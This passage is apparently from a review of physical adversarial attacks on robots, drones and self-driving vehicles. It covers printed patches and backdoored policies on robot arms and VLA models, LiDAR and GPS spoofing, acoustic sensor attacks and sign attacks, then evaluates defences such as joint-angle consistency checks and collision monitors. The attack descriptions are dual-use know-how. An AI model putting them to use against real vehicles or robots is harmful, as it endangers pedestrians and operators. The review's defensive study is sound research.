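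Printed textures can also mislead a robot whose camera moves. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimised textures for small cubes and cylinders in simulation, then placed real versions near a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The objects misled the arm as it reached for its target, though somewhat less reliably than in simulation.

### Drones and legged robots

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern to attack drones that follow a person. The drone's tracking software draws a box around the person in the camera image, and the drone flies to keep the box the same size. If the pattern makes the software draw a smaller box on part of the umbrella, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

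Xie and colleagues tested three commercial drones, without access to their software, in ten flights each. Two small models that normally follow at about two metres crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. The third, a DJI Mini 4 Pro, started 12 metres away and never crashed, but in six flights it came within nine metres, close enough for a net gun. The researchers suspect it checks its tracking more carefully than the other two.

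Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, so an umbrella alone isn't enough. But the pattern on that umbrella looks like a standing person, so optimising it may not have been necessary. In tests on recorded video against the tracking model it was designed for, the pattern scored 42.0%, while a plain photograph of the person being tracked scored 46.3%. Flights with a printed photograph would have shown whether the optimisation was needed.

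The same paper reports a 100% success rate in "closed-loop" tests on a drone the researchers built themselves. In those tests, someone carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box returned to its original size. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and the researchers counted anything within nine metres as close enough to capture, so some trials met that criterion before they began. The crash result is more informative, because from every starting distance the best patterns drew the drone to within half a metre.

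There is less evidence on legged robots. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) includes a real Unitree Go1, but the attack inserts a false obstacle directly into the route planner rather than through a sensor. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers two commercial four-legged models, both in simulation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Shi and colleagues altered commands and observations and disturbed the robot at the same time. This combination made walking controllers fail in cases where a single kind of attack had not. Partial control may therefore limit an attacker more on a walking robot than on a wheeled one, but none of these studies tests a camera-only attack on a legged robot that also reads LiDAR or odometry.

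### The physical trials side by side

| Study and robot | Sensors read | What the attacker altered | Between policy and motors | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, TurtleBot3 | Camera, LiDAR | Training; camera view, with a printed patch | Speed limits and LiDAR emergency stop, on | Number not given | 83.5% attack success with PPO |
| Rathbun and colleagues, TurtleBot2 | Depth camera | Simulator; depth view, with a foam shape | ROS navigation software, on | Velocities from two runs, plus videos | Drove into the other robot |
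| Rathbun and colleagues, Fetch | Depth camera | Simulator; depth view, with a foam shape | Motion-control software, on | Velocities from two runs, plus videos | Turned into a wall and dropped the ball |
| Wang and colleagues on TrojanRobot, UR3e arm | Camera | Software; camera view, with a trigger object | Fixed movement routines, on | 54 per condition | 17% to 56% average attack success |
| Yin and colleagues, Create 3 | Camera, position | Camera images, in software | LiDAR emergency stop, on | 40 | 40 takeovers |
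| Xie and colleagues, three commercial drones | Camera, for tracking | Camera view, with a printed umbrella | Manufacturers' software, on | 10 flights per drone | 0, 6 and 8 crashes |
| *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Franka arm | None; object positions supplied | Simulator's collision meshes | Grasps planned from known positions | 360 | Lower success on all three objects |

None of these groups repeated an attack with the control stack switched off, so the trials can't show how much protection it gave. Only two of the policies, those on the TurtleBot3 and the Create 3, read a sensor that the attacker left alone. One of these two attacks required tampering with the training, and the other required access to the camera stream. The printed-patch attacks on robot arms needed neither, but those arms ran OpenVLA, a VLA model that reads only a camera.

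### What a few indoor runs can show

One clear run shows that an attack can work on a real robot, with its noisy images, delays and imperfect motors, but estimating how often it works takes many more runs. With ten flights per drone, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is 44% to 97% for the drone that crashed eight times and 26% to 88% for the one that crashed six times, so it's unclear which is more vulnerable. The drone that never crashed could still have a true crash rate of up to 31%. The attack that took over a robot in all 40 attempts probably has a true success rate of at least 91%, but that estimate applies only to those operators, that robot and that room.

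A few runs may also be too few to show what caused a robot's behavior. An unfamiliar object in front of a depth camera might disturb any policy, including one without a backdoor. In the Daze trials, the two robots reacted differently to the same foam shape, and each reaction matched that robot's target action. That would be a strange coincidence if the shape were merely confusing. Testing a policy without a backdoor on the same shape would have been a better check.

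Rathbun and colleagues made the simulated and real rooms nearly identical in size and surrounded both with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. This was a sensible way to help the policy transfer from simulation to the real robot, but it also made the trigger, a foam shape, easy to pick out. The policy might miss it in a cluttered warehouse.

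## Tests on sensor hardware and commercial vehicles

The attacker in the TurtleBot3 experiment had only a printed patch and could not interfere with the LiDAR or the wheel sensors. An attacker with a laser, a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter has more options. Most tests of these attack tools involve cars or car sensors, and only a few involve robot arms or small indoor robots.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR

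Many LiDARs accept light of the right wavelength from any source. A spoofing attacker aims laser pulses at the sensor so that it records false distances. An injection attack adds points where there is no object, as in the frustum attack. A removal attack overwrites the points on a real object so that the object disappears from the data.

Early demonstrations took place in laboratories or against slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, list eight earlier studies that used real hardware. None involved a target approaching faster than 5 km/h or a range beyond 15 metres. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a test in which both cars moved at similar speeds, so the attacker had to track little relative motion.

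Sato and colleagues placed their device beside a straight private road. A person stood ten metres in front of the device, two metres from the lane, and a driver approached in a car with a LiDAR on its roof. The device found the LiDAR by its infrared light and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and counted how often an object detector missed the person. The table shows the percentage missed without an attack and with an attack at 60 km/h, for two LiDAR models with different detectors.

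| Distance to the person | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the person almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At that speed the car travels almost 17 metres a second, so software that first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres must brake immediately to stop in time. The samples are small. At ten scans a second, a typical rate, four runs give about 24 scans in each ten-metre band, so 96% probably means that the detector found the person in one scan. But the attack's success rate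 in that band was between 96% and 100% at all six speeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The AT128 LiDAR uses pulse fingerprinting, varying the interval between its pulses and accepting only returns with a matching interval. Manufacturers added this to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with one another, but it also blocks most simple spoofing. Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that sends pulses densely enough for some to match by chance, and it worked perfectly beyond 40 metres.

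At closer range, the evidence is much weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, where the attack mattered most, the detector missed the person about as often with the attack as without it. In the last ten metres, the detector did better under attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker effect at close range to scans in which their device failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire, which they think better hardware could fix. The detector's poor results without an attack limit what this test can show just as much.

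A human drove the car in these runs, so the researchers tested how the attacks affect a self-driving vehicle using a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It detected obstacles by grouping LiDAR points, and its LiDAR was an older model without these protections. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. When the researchers injected a false wall instead, it braked from 15 km/h to a stop and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

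This is a closed-loop result, though at walking pace. The researchers argue that the high-speed and low-speed tests together make a serious crash likely in practice, which is plausible for a vehicle that relies on LiDAR to detect obstacles. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, says that LiDAR removal leads to a collision only if the LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion and the attack continues with few interruptions until the target is close. A camera that detected the inflatable car could have prevented a collision if the software had given it enough weight.

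The spoofing device cost about $2,300 in off-the-shelf parts, plus about $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. A small team could afford this but would need expertise in optics and electronics. The attacker also needed a flat, straight road and had to know the LiDAR's height. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they note that operators may have their own defences.

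Radio interference can also corrupt LiDAR data, and it requires less careful aim than a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), an attacker in a second car pointed an antenna at a moving LiDAR and hid a chosen target with a success rate above 80%. However, the attacker had to be within four metres, and the cars stayed below 10 km/h. The version in which the attacker followed close behind was tested in only five trials of 40 metres each.

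### Moving a robot's estimated position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The usual method, scan matching, looks for the movement that best lines up the latest scan with earlier scans or a map. Spoofing can disrupt this without changing most of the scan, because some points affect the match far more than others.

Suppose a robot is in a long corridor with 100 LiDAR points on the side walls and 10 on the end wall. A point on a flat wall constrains the robot's position only in the direction n perpendicular to that wall. For position alone, the total constraint is

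H = Σ_i n_i n_iᵀ.

If the first coordinate runs along the corridor, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 100. An attacker who removes the 10 points on the end wall reduces the first entry to zero. The scan still determines the robot's sideways position, but it now fits equally well anywhere along the corridor.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a fuller version of this calculation, which includes rotation, to find places where a single spoofer would do the most harm. They looked for places where the important points lie close together in one direction, because their device can affect only about 80 degrees of the scan. The attack is harder when buildings surround the robot, because enough good points remain in other directions.

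The researchers then tested the attack outdoors on a ground vehicle, from up to 50 metres away. Three localisation programs gave average position errors of 2.8 to 8.4 metres. An error of 0.29 metres can bring a car to the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres can do so on a highway. The test figures are errors in estimated position, not measurements of a vehicle leaving its lane. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres. All three programs used LiDAR alone, so the test does not show whether another sensor would have helped.

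*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, attacked two programs that combine LiDAR with an inertial sensor and one that uses only LiDAR. The attacker injects a false wall, either flat or corner-shaped, and moves it steadily toward or away from the robot. Scan matching counts part of the wall's motion as the robot's own. The false points all shift the estimate in a consistent direction, so the errors accumulate.

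In simulations at 100 places along each of three routes, the method caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. With a real laser and sensors in an indoor space full of useful shapes, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs.

The inertial sensor was working properly throughout. It could not hold the position by itself because the software has to integrate its acceleration readings twice to get distance. A constant acceleration error b grows into a position error of

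½ b t².

With b = 0.05 metres per second squared, the error is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Fusion software therefore relies on scan matching to correct the drift, but in this attack the scan matching produces a false correction.

The inertial readings did contain enough information to expose the attack. A separate check compared the direction and speed from scan matching with those from the inertial sensor. In simulation, it caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. As with robot arms that ignore their joint readings, an untouched sensor helped only when the software used it properly.

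Nagata and colleagues report 100 runs for each dataset, but these were runs of the software with different random seeds, not 100 separate laser attacks, so the physical result rests on less data than 100 attacks would have provided. The LiDAR was a Velodyne VLP-16, an older model. The attack requires a known scan pattern, and the researchers expect that newer sensors will resist it if they randomise their timing or check for their own pulses.

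None of these tests used a cheap two-dimensional LiDAR like the one on the TurtleBot3. For such a robot, a few well-placed boxes may be a more realistic threat than a laser. The LiDAR would still measure distances correctly, but the robot's map would be out of date.

### Inertial and wheel-speed sensors

Attackers can also target the inertial sensor. *WALNUT*, the classic study by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), tested 20 models of small accelerometer from five manufacturers, of the kind found in phones and robots. These sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, which vibrates when exposed to sound at the right pitch. Sound could bias the output of 75% of the models and let an attacker control the output of 65%. The researchers used a $5 loudspeaker to add false steps to a fitness tracker, and they steered a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer by playing a music file on that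 phone.

Attacking a moving robot would be harder than these demonstrations, in which the loudspeaker was close to the sensor or in the same device. The robot's casing, its vibrations and its distance from the attacker would all add difficulty. The demonstrations still show that an accelerometer is not safe merely because it sits inside the machine.

Attacking wheel-speed sensors requires even closer access. In 2013, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues showed that an electromagnetic device placed next to the magnetic sensor of a car's anti-lock brakes could make it report a false speed. The attacker must fit hardware to the vehicle, and someone who can do that could usually damage the brakes directly. Wheel odometry is the sensor most likely to be out of reach for an attacker who never touches the robot, although its readings can still be wrong if the wheels slip.

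### False satellite positions and a correct LiDAR

Spoofed satellite positioning is an older problem than spoofed LiDAR. The attacker transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier demonstrations on drones, ships and Tesla cars. Self-driving systems usually combine satellite positions with LiDAR and inertial data, and many engineers believed this would defeat the attack in practice.

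Shen and colleagues tested whether the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo resists false GPS positions when the LiDAR and inertial data are left untouched. It usually did. Even when they searched for the most damaging false positions, 71% of the results moved the fused estimate by less than 50 centimetres. The estimate would have to move by more than 90 centimetres to send the car off the road, and by more than 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane.

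In a few cases, though, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres. The false satellite position became the dominant input, and the software eventually rejected the correct inputs. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred when the fusion software's estimate was uncertain because of sensor noise and inaccuracies in its algorithms.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. The software averages the two positions, weighting them according to their expected errors, with the same formula as for the camera and LiDAR in the corridor. It also discards any reading more than 60 centimetres from its current estimate. The satellite error is typically 20 centimetres, and the true position is 0.

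| | LiDAR error 5 cm | LiDAR error 40 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the satellite position | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Estimate after a false position of 50 cm | 3 cm | 40 cm |
| Distance of the next false position, 90 cm, from that estimate | 87 cm, rejected | 50 cm, accepted |
| New estimate | 0 cm | 72 cm |

In the right-hand column, the correct LiDAR position is 72 centimetres from the estimate, so the software rejects it as an outlier and is left with only the satellite position. Even if the LiDAR becomes precise again a moment later, the software still rejects its readings because they are too far from the estimate.

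In the attack, called FusionRipper, the attacker first measures when the software becomes vulnerable and then increases the false displacement at a growing rate. Shen and colleagues tested it on six recordings of real drives. When each attack could last up to two minutes, the best settings for each recording moved the position estimate off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

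Those settings were chosen with hindsight, but a real attacker would have to choose them in advance. The average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7% when the researchers did this with a method that took up to half a day. These are better estimates of the threat, though they still come from altered recordings and not from signals transmitted to a moving car. The researchers did test inaccurate spoofing and the effect of the car's own steering, and each changed the success rates by less than 4%.

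A camera or LiDAR that detects obstacles would not necessarily prevent the crash. In the systems Shen and colleagues describe, only the localisation software checks whether the car has left its lane. The perception software checks for other vehicles and pedestrians, and may detect none until the car is already out of its lane.

Only the satellite receiver and the LiDAR give an absolute position, so Apollo's software had the same problem as the cart with two position sensors. When the two disagreed, it gave more weight to the one with higher confidence, so an attacker could wait until that was the sensor under attack.

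*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that earlier studies of satellite spoofing overlooked the effect of the car's motion. It compares fast driving on a straight road, pulling away from a standstill, and slowing down and speeding up again through a turn. If the car's motion affects the fusion software's uncertainty, an attacker may be able to predict a good moment to attack instead of waiting for one.

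### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Attacks on road signs are the best-known physical attacks on cameras, but most studies have tested them on academic models. In 2025, researchers at the NDSS security conference reported tests of commercial sign-recognition systems. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular products, but did not generalise to others. The researchers said one likely reason is spatial memorisation, in which a system remembers a sign it has already recognised at a given place.

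Memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 usable images of a stop sign as it approaches, and an altered sign escapes recognition in 90% of images. A test on separate images would report a 90% success rate. But if the system remembers the sign after recognising it once, the attack has to succeed in all 30 images. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

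0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Errors in successive images are correlated, since a sticker that works from one angle will probably work from a slightly different one. The true probability therefore lies between 4% and 90%, and measuring it requires a test over a whole approach.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. A false sign that registers in only 10% of images has about a 96% chance of registering at least once in 30. A manufacturer can guard against this by requiring several recognitions in a row, but that also makes real signs easier to hide. Similarly, a LiDAR attack that hides an object must keep working until the car is too close to stop, whereas one that adds a false wall can cause hard braking after a few scans.

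A vehicle may still drive correctly when its vision system misses a sign in many images, because other parts of the vehicle limit the effect of those misses. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested established stop-sign attacks on a simulated driving system, and none made the car run the sign. The attackers had optimised their patterns for sign sizes that differed from those a camera records during a real approach, and had ignored how the vehicle and its driving software respond. When the researchers designed an attack that accounted for both, it made the car run stop signs.

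Braking distance shows why it matters to test an attack as the car approaches the sign. A car that can stop from 60 km/h in 20 metres can stop from 40 km/h in about 9. Half a second of reaction time adds another 5.6 metres, for a total of just under 15. At 40 km/h, an attack that hides a stop sign perfectly, but only beyond 15 metres, therefore has no effect on whether the car stops in time. The same attack could score very well on a benchmark of separate images if most of them showed the sign from farther away.

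A success rate on separate images is therefore likely to overstate how well an attack that hides something works, as with the patched television in the home-navigation test. Commercial cars are still not safe from sign attacks, since some of these attacks succeeded every time against a particular function.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

The best-known field attack on self-driving cars used a traffic cone, with no adversarial pattern or electronic equipment. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel spread videos showing how to disable Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by placing a cone on the bonnet. The car stayed stopped until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against the expansion of robotaxi services in the city.

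The protesters exploited the car's cautious response to a cone that really was on its bonnet. No sensor gave a false reading, and a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet should probably not drive on. The usual argument for redundancy does not apply, because more untouched sensors would have confirmed that the cone was there.

Published threat models tend to omit this attacker because the attack involves no change to the sensor data that researchers could optimise and no model error that they could count. Yet the attacker can keep a car stopped without any knowledge of its software, the same result that the false LiDAR wall achieved on a test vehicle with specialised laser equipment. A stationary car is usually safer than one that fails to notice a pedestrian, but it can still block traffic or an ambulance.

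### Simulations that overstate or understate an attack

In the LiDAR localisation tests, simulation overestimated the effect of one attack on KISS-ICP, one of the three programs. At the most vulnerable places in the simulation, injecting a false wall caused an average error of 16.7 metres, compared with 8.8 metres for the removal attack. In the field, injection caused an error of 4.8 metres and removal caused one of 8.4 metres.

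Nagata and colleagues trace the reversal to the laser equipment. The simulated attacker could add a complete wall to the scan, but the real one could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers, probably because of problems synchronising with the sensor. The removal attack does not need synchronisation. The routes and error measures differed, so the sizes of the errors are not strictly comparable, but the reversal is hard to explain otherwise.

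An experiment on robot arms erred in the opposite direction. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied eight physical attacks on VLAs in *Phantom Menace*, six against cameras and two against microphones. They simulated the attacks in LIBERO, then carried them out on a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. The table shows the results of the camera attacks on π0. The simulated figures are the lowest and highest task success rates across LIBERO's four suites at the strongest attack setting.

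| Attack | Simulated success (%) | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99 | 10 of 10 |
| Light projected into the scene or lens | 77–98 | 1 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference | 81–99 | 6 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes caused by a laser | 40–96 | 3 of 10 |
| Image cut and wrongly joined by electromagnetic interference | 45–95 | 0 of 10 |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 31–83 | 1 of 10 |
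| Laser aimed into the camera | 24–78 | 0 of 10 |

The physical and simulated results agree only in that attacks lowered performance in both, although Lu and colleagues describe them as strongly aligned. Under projected light, π0 succeeded in at least 77% of simulated runs on every suite, but in only one of ten attempts on the real arm. With so few attempts, the arm's true success rate could be as high as 45%, still far below 77%. OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded in only one of ten attempts on the arm under projected light, compared with 81% to 98% in the simulator.

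Several things could explain the gap. The simulator overlaid a semi-transparent picture on each image, whereas real light may also change the camera's exposure and the appearance of the objects. The real task was also different, and the researchers had only an hour of demonstrations to adapt the models to it. A model trained on less data may perform well under normal conditions but fail under slight disturbances. Someone relying on the simulator alone would have concluded that projected light was a minor threat to π0.

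The ultrasound attack complicates the distinction between touched and untouched sensors. Some cameras use a small inertial sensor to compensate for shaking. Ultrasound makes that sensor register false motion, and the camera blurs a steady image by compensating for it. The attacker disturbs an inertial sensor, but the damage appears in the image x, not in s.

None of the eight attacks altered the arm's joint readings. Lu and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's greater robustness in the simulator partly to its use of those readings and partly to its extra cameras. The cameras are the more likely reason, because the model's actions changed little in LIBERO-RIG when its state readings were wrong. On the real arm, OpenVLA-OFT failed every attempt under five of the six camera attacks, even though it had correct joint readings.

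## Defences that use the sensors an attacker cannot reach

Correct readings from one sensor can expose false readings from another, even if the policy ignores the correct ones. Wang, Xu and Li built a defence that checks a robot arm's camera image against its joint angles. One of the two models they protected, the original OpenVLA, never reads joint angles. The arm already measured these angles, but using them for defence required separate software.

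A check that compares two sensors needs a quantity that both measure and a rule for which one to trust when they disagree. As in the theory of secure state estimation, a disagreement between two sensors shows that there is an attack but not which sensor is wrong. Wang, Xu and Li decide in advance to trust the joint angles, because a patch in front of the camera cannot change them.

### Where the arm is and where the model perceives it

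The software first works out where the arm should appear in the image. It picks points on the surfaces of the wrist, palm and gripper, using the manufacturer's data on their shapes, and calculates each point's position in space from the joint angles. It then uses the camera's calibration (its position, direction and optics) to find the pixel where each point should appear. The expected arm region consists of every square in the image encoder's grid that contains at least one of these pixels.

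The defence next finds where the arm appears to be in the model's encoding of the image. The encoder describes each square of the image with a list of numbers, its features. Wang, Xu and Li used 1,000 clean images from each LIBERO suite to record the typical features of the arm and of the background, and how much they vary. The software compares each square of a new image with both records and gives it a weight w_k, which is high if the square resembles the arm more than the background. The weights add up to 1.

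The alarm score is the typical distance between the two locations:

D = √( Σ_k w_k d_k² )

Here d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square in the expected arm region, and is zero inside that region. Suppose that in a clean image 99% of the weight lies on the arm and 1% lies three squares away. The score is √(0.01 × 9) = 0.3. If a patch ten squares from the arm attracts 20% of the weight, the score rises to √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. A patch that hides the real arm's features can also raise the score, because the weight shifts to squares outside the arm region.

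When the score D exceeds a threshold, the software looks for the squares responsible. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects D, averages the result over 16 noisy copies of the image, and ranks the squares outside the expected arm region. It then blocks the encoder's attention to the top-ranked square, so that its information doesn't reach the other squares, and recalculates D. It keeps blocking squares until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a set limit, and the policy then acts on the remaining squares.

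### Detection and recovery

Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold without using any attacks. They added patches of random noise to clean images and chose a threshold that raised an alarm on fewer than 5% of these images. At this setting, the check caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. A run can involve hundreds of images, so these low rates could still mean several false alarms per run. The false alarms did little harm, probably because the software blocks only a few squares each time. When there was no attack, OpenVLA's average success rate was 68% with or without the defence.

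Compared with five detectors that use only the image, the joint-angle check helps most when the false content looks normal. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attack was a second, natural-looking robot arm, the joint-angle check scored 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0, while the best image-only detector scored 0.781 and 0.713. Today's optimised patches often look strange enough for an image-only detector to catch. Against these patches, a detector that flags features unlike those of clean images scored at least 0.942 on OpenVLA and did slightly better than the joint-angle check on π0.

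The table shows task success rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 runs per suite.

| Model | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68 | 68 |
| OpenVLA | UADA patch | 0 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack patch | 2 | 62 |
| OpenVLA | Second robot arm | 4 | 60 |
| π0 | None | 92 | 92 |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack patch | 21 | 89 |
| π0 | Second robot arm | 45 | 83 |

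The defence recovers most of the lost performance, which suggests that these patches rarely cover anything the robot needs to see. Blocking a patch over the target object would leave the robot unable to find the object.

With the defence on, the physical WidowX arm put the toy duck in the bowl in 16 of 20 patched attempts, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence and 19 of 20 without a patch. The software detected the attack in all 20 patched attempts. Chance could explain the gap between 16 and 19, but not the improvement from 5 to 16. The trials covered only one task and one kind of patch.

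The check also depends on accurate camera calibration. If someone knocks the camera, the expected arm region no longer matches the image, and the score rises without any attack. In simulation, the check detected a 5-degree camera rotation with an AUROC of about 0.95. That is useful for maintenance, but an operator can't tell from the alarm whether the cause is a knocked camera or a patch. Changes in lighting and background caused less trouble, and the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every attack without retraining.

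### Attackers who know about the check

Wang, Xu and Li also tried two adaptive attacks. The first was the version of UADA with a penalty for changing the real arm's features, which weakened as the penalty grew. In the second, the attacker knew the whole detection method and minimised

L_UADA + λD,

where L_UADA is the ordinary attack's loss and λ sets the importance of avoiding detection. With a small λ, the patch still disrupted the robot but the check caught it. With a large λ, it became harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise.

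These results are encouraging, but both attacks are variants of UADA, and the researchers ran them only against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. UADA tends to produce patches that resemble a robot arm, which the check is designed to detect. An attacker could instead start from an objective unrelated to the arm.

Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this limit. Suppose the gripper is 40 centimetres along a table and a cup is at 60, but a patch makes the model estimate the cup's position as 75. The model still locates its arm correctly, so the score stays low even though the gripper misses the cup.

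They argue that such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, so it may not transfer to other tasks. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants one patch for many robots. But the limited-view attacker watches the robot start its task before designing the patch, and one of the attack's two aims is to shift where the model looks for the named objects. Nobody appears to have tested the joint-angle check against this attack.

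The defence could also miss a sticker on the gripper, because the sticker would lie inside the expected arm region, where d_k is zero and the software never blocks squares. The researchers moved patches to 50 positions and still detected them well one or two squares from the arm, but that test did not include patches on the arm itself.

### Detecting a patch without removing its effect

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the joint angles and the camera calibration, but uses them to reduce the attention scores where the arm should be, because a model normally attends to its own arm. Any other region that holds the model's attention for a long time is treated as suspect. The software tries several edits to each suspect region and scores them mainly by how much they reduce the attention the region receives, with a smaller bonus if the model becomes more certain of its next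 action. This bonus could be misleading, since a targeted patch can make a model very certain of the wrong action, but the formula limits the bonus's influence.

Under the UADA patch, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. An existing method that uses a separate image-segmentation model to remove patches reached 40.8%. RECLAIM takes an average of 549 milliseconds per control step, so the robot makes fewer than two decisions a second. That may be acceptable for moving a bowl, but it is slow for tasks with objects that are already moving.

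Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, use no trusted sensor. They found a feature inside the model that becomes active when a patch is in view, and trained a simple classifier to recognise attacks. When the classifier detects a patch, their software weakens that feature. They tested the defence on the Long suite with a patch that appeared ten times during each run. It raised the success rate of π0.5 from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. The other three improvements they report are 1 to 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance in 500 runs.

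The classifier caught more than 80% of patched images with under 1% false alarms, so poor detection doesn't explain the small gains. Even when the researchers told the software exactly when the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded in only 29.2% of runs. Weakening one feature leaves most of the patch's effect in place. The joint-angle check has the advantage of showing where the image conflicts with the arm's true position, so the software can block that part of the image. The experiments used different models and attack schedules, so the size of the difference between their results means little.

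### A collision monitor between the policy and the motors

For a wheeled robot, a simpler defence is to check the policy's commands without changing the policy. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents one such check, available in an open-source navigation package. The monitor receives the policy's speed command and reads the LiDAR directly, bypassing the robot's map and route planner. The user defines zones around the robot. If at least four LiDAR points (the default) fall inside a zone, the monitor stops the robot, slows it by a fixed ratio or caps its speed, depending on the zone. In another mode, it estimates the time to a collision and slows the robot to keep that time above a set minimum.

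The example in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* has a stop zone that extends 40 centimetres ahead of the robot, inside a larger zone where the robot slows to 30% of its speed. Suppose the larger zone extends one metre, and a floor patch makes a TurtleBot3 drive at a wall at 0.2 metres per second. The monitor slows the robot to 0.06 metres per second when it is a metre from the wall and stops it at about 40 centimetres, even though the policy still commands 0.2 metres per second.

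Other commands pass straight through, as the table shows.

| Deceived policy's command | Monitor's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at a wall | Slows, then stops the robot | No collision, but the robot is stuck |
| Stop | None | The robot never reaches its goal |
| Turn the wrong way across open floor | None | The robot goes where the attacker wants |
| Drive toward a downward staircase | None, if the LiDAR scans horizontally above the floor | The robot falls |

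A monitor of this kind can only reduce the robot's speed. At best, it turns a dangerous attack into one that wastes time. That is a large improvement for a heavy robot that works near people, but the monitor does not hinder an attacker who only wants to stop deliveries.

Huang and colleagues trained four behaviours into their TurtleBot3, but a collision monitor is meant to prevent only one of them, driving at an obstacle. *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the January version of that study, reports that the robot's software used full-resolution LiDAR scans for collision avoidance and emergency braking, and stayed on in every trial. Yet one photographed run of this behaviour ended in a collision. The likely reason is that the stopping distance was 16 centimetres, measured from a sensor mounted on the robot's body, which left very little room in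 front of the robot. How well a collision monitor protects a robot therefore depends on its settings.

Nav2's monitor stops the robot if a sensor sends no new data, but by default it waits two seconds. In that time, a TurtleBot3 at its top speed of 0.22 metres per second travels 44 centimetres, more than the depth of the stop zone in the example. The monitor adjusts the last scan for the robot's own movement, so it would still stop the robot for a wall it had already measured, but not for a person who had just stepped into the way. One of Nav2's sample configurations uses 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner, which reduces the distance to about 4 centimetres. Nav2's documentation also warns that the monitor runs on an ordinary processor and doesn't provide the hard real-time guarantees of certified safety equipment.

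### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a certain size, whatever its pattern, while tests cover only the patches somebody tried. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides one for VLAs. It assumes that the attacker can alter only one small region of the image, in an unknown location, and cannot alter the joint readings.

The method uses a set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the permitted size. Let A_i be the action the model chooses with mask i on the image, and A_ij the action it chooses with masks i and j together. The software accepts A_i only if, for every second mask j,

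d(A_ij, A_i) ≤ τ Q_ij.

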